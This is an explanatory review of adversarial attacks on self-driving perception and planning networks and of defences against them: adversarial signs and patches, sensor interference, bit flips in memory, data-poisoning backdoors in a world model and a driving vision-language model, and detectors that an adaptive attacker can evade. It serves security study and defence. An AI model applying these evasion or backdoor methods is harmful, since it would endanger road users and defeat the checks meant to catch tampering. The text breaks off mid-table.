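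Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how a car would respond to altered stop signs. They printed signs from three published attacks, including RP2, and filmed them along a car's direction of travel at distances between 45 and 4 metres. They measured how often four networks detected the signs at each distance, then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, driving at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h). The most effective attack hid the sign from the network it was tested on 71.2% of the time, but the simulated car did not cross the stop line in any run.

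The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, one of the networks still detected it in 90.4% of frames despite the attack. The car takes 0.37 seconds to cover those 5 metres, which is enough time for at least three frames at ten frames per second. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the sign in three frames in a row less than once in 1,000 approaches. The car's tracker had therefore already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

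This defence failed when Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and how the sign grows in the image. The violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the original attacks had caused no violations. The earlier attackers had optimised for the wrong goal, and an attacker who considers the whole car can do much better, at least in simulation.

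### Thirty tests on commercial cars

Some of the same researchers then tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One model recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, giving five pairs of car and sign type. The researchers attacked each pair with three published methods, designing one version of each attack on each of two public neural networks. They drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations.

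Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers reported that their patterns transferred to unfamiliar networks 51.6% of the time on average. One method had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four of these cars.

Both successful patterns worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and each worked in all three runs. The average therefore understates the risk for that car and sign, since two of the six patterns succeeded and an attacker needs only one. Other cars of that model with the same software may have the same weakness.

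Three runs per combination are also very few. If a pattern fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs, so their average rate is probably low. The tests took place in sunshine on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour. They measured whether the car showed the driver the right sign, so we can't tell from them whether any car would have failed to brake.

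### Signs that the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Once these cars recognise a sign, they store it in memory until they pass its position.

Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car could recognise the sign. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, then

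P(sign stays hidden) = pᵐ.

A false sign has to succeed only once, since the car will then remember it:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

The number of moments is roughly the distance over which the car can read the sign, divided by the distance it travels while recognising it. If the sign is readable for 30 metres and recognition takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during recognition, which gives about ten moments. The table uses an attack that succeeds half the time.

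| Moments | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A success rate averaged over all distances can therefore be very misleading. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to RP2, for an attacker who knows the network, its success rate fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%. The pattern hid the sign almost always beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. For another method, they calculated success rates of 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating a false one. They did not test false signs on the four cars, although their formula suggests that false signs are the greater danger.

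The moments are not really independent, because a pattern that fools a network at 20 metres will often fool it at 19 metres too. If the attack succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, both probabilities would stay at 50%. A very reliable attack can also still work, since one that succeeds 99% of the time at each moment hides a sign through all ten about 90% of the time. Memory also cannot explain the whole result, because the only car that the attacks fooled does remember signs, and the only car without such a memory was never fooled.

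A car's memory protects pedestrians much less than it protects signs. A sign stays where it is, so a car can safely keep it in memory for a minute, but a person moves. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, trackers typically keep an undetected object for three seconds at most. A low success rate for attacks on stop signs is therefore weak evidence that hiding a person would be as hard.

### When other software overrules the network

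*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. All three had done well in a public research competition and relied on cameras without lidar. In these closed-loop tests, the attacker knew the neural network's weights but nothing about the software around it, and could place one printed patch in the scene.

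Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. In the tests on TCP, a patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did a patch made without accounting for how the simulator's lighting changes colours.

Steering the car off course was much harder. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's network plan a path to the left, into oncoming traffic, but the car kept driving straight. TCP and NEAT both compare the planned path with the car's satellite position. If the path points too far from the next point on the route, a simple rule overrides the network and steers the car towards that point. Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the car still kept to its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane.

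The attack on NEAT failed even without the rules, probably because its controller, a short formula that turns the planned path into steering commands, can smooth out a disturbance. Wong and colleagues calculate that the location rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town.

The stopping attacks may have succeeded because a rule that compares the path with the route does not flag a stop. The location rules also depend on correct satellite positions, which this attacker could not alter. The study covered only two places in one simulated town, so it is better evidence that such rules can work than of how often they would.

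### Planners without a final check

Newer end-to-end planners may lack this protection. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called DERAIL on four recent research planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner starts with a fixed set of possible paths, from 20 in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in the largest version of GTRS. A neural network scores the paths, and the planner chooses the one with the highest score, with no separate program to check whether it is safe.

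If two paths have close scores, a small disturbance can reverse their ranking. Suppose a safe path scores 4.1 and one that runs into the car ahead scores 3.9. An attack that lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.15 each reverses the choice, so the car may switch abruptly to the path that causes a crash. DERAIL searches for image changes that favour paths with reckless acceleration, a swerve or sudden braking.

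Bouzidi and colleagues tried two kinds of attack, both using full knowledge of the planner's weights. In one, they changed each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In the other, they digitally pasted a patch onto the nearest vehicle, with half the vehicle's apparent width and height. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner's car was at fault for a collision. The patch tests have a separate baseline because they used only scenes with a vehicle close ahead.

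| Planner | No attack | Altered pixels | No attack, patch scenes | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The attack in the third column works only if the attacker can change the camera's data inside the car, which means breaking in first. The patch is closer to what someone could do from the roadside, and it did much less damage. Even the patch results probably overstate what an attacker could do, because Bouzidi and colleagues tested the patch on the same scenes they had used to design it and never printed it. In a separate test of altered pixels, a pattern designed for one family of planners had almost no effect on the other.

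The study also reports a 100% "attack success rate" for altered pixels, but it counts any drop in a planner's driving score as a success. By that measure, even random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of recorded drives, so the collision rates are more informative.

The benchmark that Bouzidi and colleagues used, *NAVSIM* (2024), has the planner choose a path only once, from one set of real sensor data, although they describe their evaluation as closed-loop. The simulated car then follows that path for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. At 50 km/h, it travels 56 metres on a single decision. If the planner updated its path ten times a second, the car would travel only 1.4 metres before the planner could correct the path.

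The collision rates could therefore be too high for a brief attack. They could also be too low for a lasting one, because *BLUE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM does not model errors that compound as the car drives. *NAVSIM* did find that its scores match closed-loop results better than an older measure, the distance from a human driver's path. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked the text inputs of driving models instead of their cameras, found that open-loop errors like this distance do not fully capture the effect on safety, and that the harm in closed loop varied with the model and the type of incident.

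The results for DERAIL and TCP are compatible. In both cases the attack changed the path the network preferred, but only TCP had a rule that could reject the new path. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a non-learned check between the scores and the controls. Waymo says its cars already have a separate layer that checks every path, so these collision rates should not be applied to its taxis.

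### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data, with the right answers. Engineers choose the weights w to solve

minimise over w: the largest L(f(x + δ), y) that any allowed δ can cause.

For the two-pixel network, this might produce the new score z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4. The original image now scores 0.3. A change of 0.05 per pixel can lower the score by at most 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15, so the network still reports the stop sign. But a change of 0.11 per pixel can lower it by 0.33, and the network then misses the sign again.

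Training on attacks thus protects against the kinds and sizes of change that engineers included. A printed patch can replace part of the image with any colours, so training on faint changes to every pixel may not help much against it. Training for general robustness also has limits. GTRS-Aug's training makes it more robust to altered images, and it was the most resistant to patterns designed for other planners. But when the attacker knew its weights, altered pixels raised its collision rate from 9.5% to 45.0%.

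### Adding other sensors

A sticker that fools a camera does not change a lidar's distance measurements, so combining the two sensors can help protect the car. How much it helps depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and an attack makes the camera place her at 40. If the software averages the two measurements, it places her at 30 metres, which is 10 metres too far away. If it compares them first, the 20-metre difference shows that something is wrong.

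In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two driving programs that combine cameras with lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in CARLA. They attacked only the cameras. The first attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second imitated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the picture. The third altered pixels to create ghost objects. None of the attacks required access to the driving programs.

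The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 with every frame blurred, and 36 with only every eleventh frame blurred, or about two a second. A score of 36 corresponds to two collisions with vehicles. The scores fell even though the lidar was intact. Training on data in which both sensors always work does little to make a network learn to drive with only one.

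Interfuser has a safety controller that limits what its network can do, and its score generally fell less, though constant blur still reduced it from 74 to 1.5. The other results are erratic. Transfuser scored 100 when medium-strength interference affected every fourth frame, but 21.6 when it affected only every eleventh. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without one, because in the normal run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, where a single collision cuts the score by 40%, so small differences mean little, but the drop under constant blur is too large to dismiss.

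An attacker can also try to deceive both sensors at once. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research on physical objects that evade lidar detection, and on others that evade networks combining lidar and cameras. A second sensor still makes an attack harder, because such an object is more difficult to design and place than a sticker.

### Detecting the attack

Ordinary runtime monitors check for accidental errors, but a detector can also learn to recognise signs of an attack. AD², built by Sahu and colleagues, compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two consecutive frames, because an attack often disturbs the match between them. It has 1.1 million weights, takes 0.16 milliseconds per check, and classified all 4,450 test samples correctly.

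The detector achieved that perfect score only on the three attacks it was trained on, in the same simulator but on a different route. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These recognised the blur but could not distinguish images with ghost objects from normal ones at all. It is therefore doubtful whether a detector would recognise an attack its designers had not anticipated.

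False alarms could also be a problem. The test produced none in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or 60 false alarms an hour at ten checks a second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they have not tested this.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Suppose engineers add a detector to the original two-pixel network that raises an alarm whenever the second pixel is brighter than 0.54. It catches the first attack, which raised that pixel to 0.55. An attacker who knows the rule can change each pixel by 0.03 instead. The pixels become 0.57 and 0.53, and the score is 2.28 − 1.59 − 0.7 = −0.01, so the network misses the sign and the detector raises no alarm.

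The same method works on a larger scale. The attacker adds the detector to the optimisation problem,

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ·D(x + δ),

where D is the detector's suspicion and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding it. A test that reuses old attacks shows only that the detector catches people who ignore it. If a network has trained on attacks, the attacker can calculate a new pattern from its new weights. If a car combines sensors, the attacker can look for the one it trusts most in a given situation. If it relies on location rules, the attacker can try to falsify its satellite position.

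Morgulis and colleagues write that early defences looked promising until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised a stronger attack that broke every defence published by then.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disrupt. This argument is plausible for blur and interference, where the attacker has only rough control over the image. It is less convincing for ghost objects, because an attacker who can alter individual pixels can also adjust them to evade the detector.

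Simple filters need the same scrutiny. In a smaller set of drives, Bouzidi and colleagues smoothed the attacked images before they reached the planner. This cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44% to 27% but hardly helped the GTRS planners. They apparently did not redesign the attack to survive the smoothing, so even the DiffusionDrive result may overstate the protection.

A convincing test would give the attacker a full description of the defence and time to redesign the attack, then measure in closed loop whether the car still drives safely. Wong and colleagues measured the car's movement, but their attacker knew only the network. They recommend that future studies also consider attackers who know the code and settings of the software around the network.

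## What happens when the network itself is altered?

Adversarial examples fool a network without changing it, but changing the network itself can be far more effective. An attacker might alter the weights in a car's memory, or add training examples that teach the network a hidden rule. Memory errors can also corrupt weights, so this is a safety problem as much as a security one.

### What one bit can do

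A computer stores each weight as a row of binary digits, or bits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit s gives the sign, eight bits form a whole number E called the exponent, and the other 23 form a fraction m between 0 and 1. The weight is

w = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m).

For a weight of 0.5, m is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those eight digits flips to 1, E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38, while flipping any other bit changes the weight much less.

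| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Top bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10^38 |

Each step in a network computes a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so a weight of 1.7 × 10^38 dominates the sum unless its input is almost exactly zero. The error then spreads through the later layers. But 23 of a weight's 32 bits store the fraction, so most random bit flips are fairly harmless.

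Engineers often convert weights to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, then multiply the integers by a scale factor during the calculation. In this format the first bit stands for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. This is a serious error, but flipping one bit can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier research in which fixed-point formats, which limit a number's range in a similar way, gave the best balance between saving memory and resisting flips.

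In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that even 8-bit networks are vulnerable to flips in the few numbers, including the offsets b, that they keep in a more precise format. In one image classifier, a random flip among these numbers cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip among the 8-bit weights typically changed nothing. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of a network's bits, so an accidental flip will almost always hit one of them, but an attacker can target the more precise numbers. When the researchers could flip any bits they chose, they reduced ten networks, none of them built for driving, to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, usually with 24 flips or fewer.

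### Flips by accident and on purpose

Memory chips hold each bit as a tiny electrical charge. Radiation and temperature changes can flip bits at random, according to *VAP* (2024). Steiner, Kraft and colleagues (2021) add in *An LPDDR4 Safety Model for Automotive Applications* that the charge can leak away, and that this gets worse as manufacturers shrink the memory cells.

Some bit flips make a program crash or hang, which a restart can fix. A corrupted weight is more dangerous because the program keeps running. If a flip damages one camera image, the next image replaces it a tenth of a second later. But the car uses the same weights for every image, so a wrong weight affects all of them until the network is reloaded.

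People can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, where the program has no permission to write. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar did this in *GPUHammer* (2025) on a workstation graphics processor with error correction switched off. They produced only eight flips in the parts of the memory they tested, but a single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of image networks by 56% to 80%.

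Rowhammer requires the attacker's program to run on the same processor as the network. That can happen in the cloud, where several customers may share a processor, but a driverless taxi doesn't need to run strangers' programs. An attacker would first have to break into the driving computer, and might then find easier ways to cause a crash. Rowhammer is a greater concern if a car's designers let less trusted software, such as a music app, share memory with the driving network, because the attack can get around the permissions that separate them.

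### What error-correcting memory corrects

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data, often 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flipped bit causes mismatches in a combination of groups that identifies the bit, so the memory can flip it back. Two flips cause a combination of mismatches that no single flip could, so the memory detects an error but can't determine which bits to correct. Three or more flips can cause the same mismatches as one, in which case the memory flips the wrong bit and reports nothing unusual.

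Buch (2023), in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, calculates how often larger errors slip through. With d data bits and e check bits, only one in 2^e of all possible patterns is valid. Each valid pattern also has d + e neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and the memory treats all of these as single flips. The share of arbitrary larger errors that it misses is therefore

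(1 + d + e) / 2^e = (1 + 64 + 8) / 256 ≈ 29%.

If the memory detected errors without correcting them, the share would be 1/256, or 0.4%. Steiner and colleagues consider detection more important than correction in a car, because the car can move to a safe state once it detects an error. But without correction, the car would have to react to every flip, including those that correction would have repaired without interruption. Buch therefore suggests adding a separate detection check after the correction, or using more check bits.

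For one type of car memory, Buch attributes about 70% of the expected failures to single-bit errors and 30% to larger errors or wrong addresses. A wrong address is especially hard to detect because the memory returns the contents of another location, along with check bits that match them. These figures are shares of all expected failures, so they don't measure how often a failure occurs in a car on the road.

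Protection can also add errors. Many LPDDR4 memory chips used in cars correct single bit flips internally. Steiner and colleagues calculate that when two bits flip, this correction introduces a third error in about 17% of cases. The chip also cannot report errors that it cannot correct. A second code outside the chip can report these errors, but in the design they modelled, it leaves only half of the memory for data. Micron, a memory manufacturer and Buch's employer, says a newer scheme avoids such overhead and provides 15% to 25% more bandwidth.

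Until 2026, switching on error correction stopped the known Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with correction off, including hundreds of double flips and two triple flips. With correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on one processor. Some corrupted data still got past the correction, and they used it to take control of the computer. OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, relays NVIDIA's advice that error correction "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself".

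The tests used workstation processors, not the chips in cars. But each uncorrectable error disabled the processor until someone reset it, which would matter in a car even if no corrupted data got through. If a car lost its only driving processor this way, it would be in the most serious of Cruise's five degraded states and would have to stop using a backup system. An attacker could exploit the protection to choose when that happens.

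### Two chosen bits in openpilot

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAFI, a method for studying how flipped bits in a network's weights affect a moving car. The researchers tested it in closed loop on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. The openpilot network estimates the positions of the lane and the vehicle ahead and predicts a path, which other software turns into steering and speed commands.

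The simulated car started at 56 km/h, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The researchers used four scenarios: the road curved, the vehicle ahead slowed for an intersection, it stopped for an obstacle, or a third vehicle cut in. They tried to cause five types of fault: acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering to either side. They ran each combination of scenario and fault type 20 times, for a total of 400 runs per setting.

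The researchers flipped two bits in every faulty run. They estimated which 100 weights contributed most to the accuracy of the predicted path, tried flips within those weights, and kept the ones that shifted the path furthest in the dangerous direction. They also chose moments when a mistake would do the most harm, such as when the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead and already less than about 2.5 seconds behind it.

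| Bits | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | Not applicable | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen | 0% | 0% |
| Random, within the 20 most important weights | Random | 3.0% | 0% |
| Random, within the 20 most important weights | Chosen | 1.5% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 21.5% | 59.0% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 24.5% | 61.0% |

The choice of bits made nearly all the difference. Also choosing the moment added only two or three percentage points, which could be chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two sets of 400 runs is about six or seven points here. One likely reason is that a flipped weight stays wrong, so the car eventually reaches a dangerous moment anyway. The "random" moments also fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. Choosing the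 moment did shorten the average time to a collision, from 6.9 to 5.1 seconds.

Steering faults were the most destructive. When the researchers aimed only to steer the car left or right, 85% to 87.5% of runs ended in a side collision, which took about 2.9 seconds on average. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds might prevent many of these collisions, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe a simulated driver who could take over.

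Flipping two particular bits has the same effect on the car whether radiation or a person flips them. But an attacker who knows the network's weights and can reach them is much more likely than radiation to flip a dangerous pair. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible double flips in a system of this kind. If a million of them were dangerous, about one in 53,000 random double flips would be dangerous, while the attacker could pick a dangerous one every time.

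No collisions occurred in 400 runs with random flips, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The random flips were also limited to sign bits, whereas the search for damaging flips found them in both sign and exponent bits. A more realistic test would flip any of the 32 bits, which would include many harmless changes to the fraction but also some drastic changes to the exponent.

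Zhao and colleagues used double flips, reasoning that standard error-correcting memory cannot correct them. Such memory corrects two flips if they fall in different protected groups of bits, and detects them if they fall in the same group. The search does not appear to require that both bits fall in the same group. The collision rates therefore apply to a car that has no working error correction or that keeps driving after its memory reports an error.

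The main tests used an old version of openpilot, 0.8.9. A smaller test used version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights, and covered only acceleration faults in two scenarios. Flipping chosen bits caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs, so the weakness is not confined to the old network. However, the study assumes that the attacker can already flip chosen bits in the car's memory and does not demonstrate this on a real vehicle.

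### A rule that training hides

Someone who can influence a network's training can alter its behaviour without access to any car. One way is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. Training reduces the loss on these examples just as it does on the others.

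Suppose a network reports a person when the score z = 4x − 1 is above zero, where x is the strength of the evidence for a person. Poisoned examples could teach it the rule

z = 4x − 1 − 5t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 if it isn't. A clearly visible person with x = 0.9 scores 2.6 without the trigger and −2.4 with it. In every scene without the trigger, the two rules give exactly the same score.

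The trigger for a backdoor can be ordinary. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones and patches of mud as triggers, and the cones activated the backdoor in four real road settings. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was the way nearby vehicles moved, with no unusual object in the scene.

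An attacker can also plant a backdoor by flipping bits. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier attack that alters a few bits in a network's last layer so that the network fails only when a trigger appears.

### The rider who disappears

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in VaViM, a world model that takes four frames from a front camera and predicts the next four. A second network, VaVAM, uses the world model's internal description of the future to plan the car's path.

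Shuai and colleagues used an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow as the trigger. In 5% of the training clips, they edited the rider into the first four frames of ordinary driving footage and left the next four unchanged, so the rider suddenly disappeared. The world model learned that such riders vanish, and it predicted an empty road when one approached. The researchers did not tamper with the planner or its training examples.

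| World model | Rider erased from all predicted frames | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned clips | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned clips | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned clips | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

These figures are for cases in which the rider was visible in all four observed frames. When the rider was missing from some frames, the combined rate for the 5% model fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. A real rider would usually stay in view for more than four frames, so the higher figure is probably closer to the success rate of the intended attack.

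The backdoor also affected similar road users. A rider in blue activated it in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as a sign that the backdoor responds mainly to the chosen rider. The unintended activations could also help a developer discover the backdoor, because tests with many kinds of riders might show that too many were disappearing from the network's detections.

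The planned path would not necessarily lead to a collision, because the study did not run in closed loop and the planner had no chance to correct its path as the rider came closer. The researchers inserted the rider by editing images, and tested one system that relied on a front camera. In a car with lidar, a separate path checker might still reject the path, since the rider is physically there and the backdoor changes only the world model's predictions.

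### A backdoor in a model that answers questions

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combined graffiti on a building with a question in Chinese, whereas the training questions were in English. The model gave the attacker's chosen output in every triggered test with 10% poisoned examples, and in 75% of them with 2.5%.

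The attack's success depended mostly on the language of the question. On the larger of two versions of the model, a question in Chinese alone succeeded in 95% of tests on average, graffiti alone in 11.7%, and the combination in 90%. Someone who painted a wall but could not control the question would therefore rarely succeed. BadDreamer's trigger is more worrying in this respect because anyone could dress as the rider.

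The results also provide less evidence about driving, because the model answered questions and did not steer a car. Its output would endanger someone only if other software acted on it. The success rates for individual settings are all multiples of 5%, which suggests each comes from about 20 triggered tests. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

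Companies normally test a network on examples outside its training set before releasing it. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the test cannot reveal the backdoor. In BadDreamer, the poisoned world model even did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary clips. Its videos looked more realistic, and the planner's average error was 33.8, compared with 37.2 for the clean model, so a company that compared only these scores would have chosen the poisoned model.

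Including a few triggered examples in the validation set might not help either. Shuai and colleagues used 6,019 validation clips. If six had contained the rider and the network had failed on all six, the overall result would have changed by only 0.1 percentage points, which engineers could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

Long test drives have a similar weakness. A fleet might drive for months without meeting the trigger, but an attacker can produce it on purpose at a chosen crossing. The fleet's good crash record, though accurate, would not predict what happens there.

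### Signatures and secure boot

A digital signature lets a car check who released a model. The company uses a hash function H to calculate a short fingerprint of the weights w, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(w)).

The car recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the car rejects the file. The check takes little time because the car runs it only when it installs or loads the model. Secure boot applies the same idea to starting the computer. A small, unchangeable program in the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software and its weights.

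An attacker who steals the secret key can sign anything. Old models keep their valid signatures, so a car needs to refuse versions older than its current one. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall a model with a known weakness. Neither signatures nor secure boot can detect a bit that flips in memory while the car is driving.

A signature proves where a model came from, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves well. If poisoned clips enter a company's own training data, the company will sign the resulting network, and every car will accept it. A signature check would also have approved the Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses, because that update was a genuine release with no attacker involved.

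### Checking the weights during driving

The car can detect later changes by checking its weights repeatedly while it drives. Yan and colleagues describe several methods that store a checksum or hash for each group of weights. With k check bits, an arbitrary change has about a 1 in 2^k chance of going undetected, which is 1 in 4 for 2 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

Suppose a network has 100 million weights of 4 bytes each, and the car can read 100 gigabytes a second from memory. Reading all the weights takes 4 milliseconds. If the car checks a tenth of them with each frame, the reading adds 0.4 milliseconds per frame, and it checks the whole network once a second. In the openpilot tests, steering faults took about 2.9 seconds on average to cause a collision, so a check this frequent could often leave time to respond.

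Yan and colleagues report that one published method of checking the weights adds 9.1% to the computation and another adds 9.7% to the running time, both on small images. The car must also store the correct checksums securely, because an attacker who can change them along with the weights will pass the check. When the check finds an error, something else has to drive while the computer reloads a clean copy of the weights.

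Checksums on the weights do not protect the program that uses them. Yan and colleagues altered 154,554 branching points in a mathematical library, one at a time. Only 85 of the changes reduced the network's accuracy and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout, but an attacker who knows the library could look for those 85. ObfusBFA makes vulnerable bits harder to find by inserting random dummy operations that shift their positions in memory. Neither checksums nor dummy operations protect against a backdoor introduced during training, because the weights in memory are exactly the ones the company released.

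### Limits on values

A simpler defence is to limit the values inside the network. If engineers have never observed a value above 10 at a given point in the network, the software can replace any larger value there with 10. This takes only a quick comparison and removes the extremely large values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. However, a limit that is too tight can distort the network's response to a rare but real situation.

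Range limits do not stop errors that produce plausible values. For example, a flipped sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, which is within any reasonable range. Abumandour and colleagues found that range limits made no difference to their attack on 8-bit image and speech networks, because those networks already restrict values to nearly the same range.

Other researchers redesign or retrain the network to make it less sensitive to bit flips. According to Yan and colleagues, four such defences reduce accuracy by 1.2% to 4.1%. One of them, Aegis, lets the network produce its answer from a randomly chosen layer, so a flip in a later layer may not affect the answer. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked an image network protected by Aegis, they needed a median of six flips instead of four. In a car, losing accuracy on every journey could easily do more harm than the rare flips these defences protect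 against.

### Tracing the data and searching for triggers

The most direct protection against a backdoor is to keep poisoned clips out of the training data. Tracking data provenance helps with this. It means recording where each clip came from, who labelled it and every later change. A company can then reject clips from unknown sources, and if it discovers a poisoned clip, it can find others from the same source and retrain the network without them. Keeping these records is laborious, and a strict policy would exclude much of the public data and many of the ready-made networks that developers now build on.

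Provenance has the same limit as a signature. A trusted employee can mislabel a clip, and an attacker can stage a scene in front of a trusted car, so developers also need to examine what the clips show. In BadDreamer's poisoned clips, a rider disappears between two consecutive frames. An automatic check for objects that vanish without passing behind anything might have caught many of these clips, but an attacker who knew about the check could evade it by having the rider pass behind a van before disappearing.

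Developers can also search a trained network for triggers. One method uses the mathematics of adversarial examples to look for a small pattern that causes the same wrong answer in many images. An unusually small and effective pattern may be a trigger. This method works much better for triggers such as stickers and patches than for a rider who moves through four frames, a question in another language or a particular movement of nearby vehicles.

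Another approach is to insert many objects into test scenes and check whether the planned path responds sensibly. Combining 1,000 objects, 20 colours and 50 positions gives a million scenes, which a computer could test in 28 hours at ten scenes a second. If the trigger combines two such objects, there are about 500 billion pairs, and the same computer would need roughly 1,600 years. More computers would shorten the search, but it would still cover only the objects and movements the developers thought to include.

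## How are safety and security assessed together?

A car may miss a pedestrian because a bit has flipped in its memory, because its neural network performs poorly in the dark, or because someone has put a misleading pattern in front of its camera. The danger to the pedestrian is the same in each case, but engineers assess the three causes under different standards, whose methods can rank the same weakness differently.

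### A standard for each origin

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The heater for the camera window breaks |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Insufficiencies, where nothing has broken | The network barely recognises a dark rain cape |
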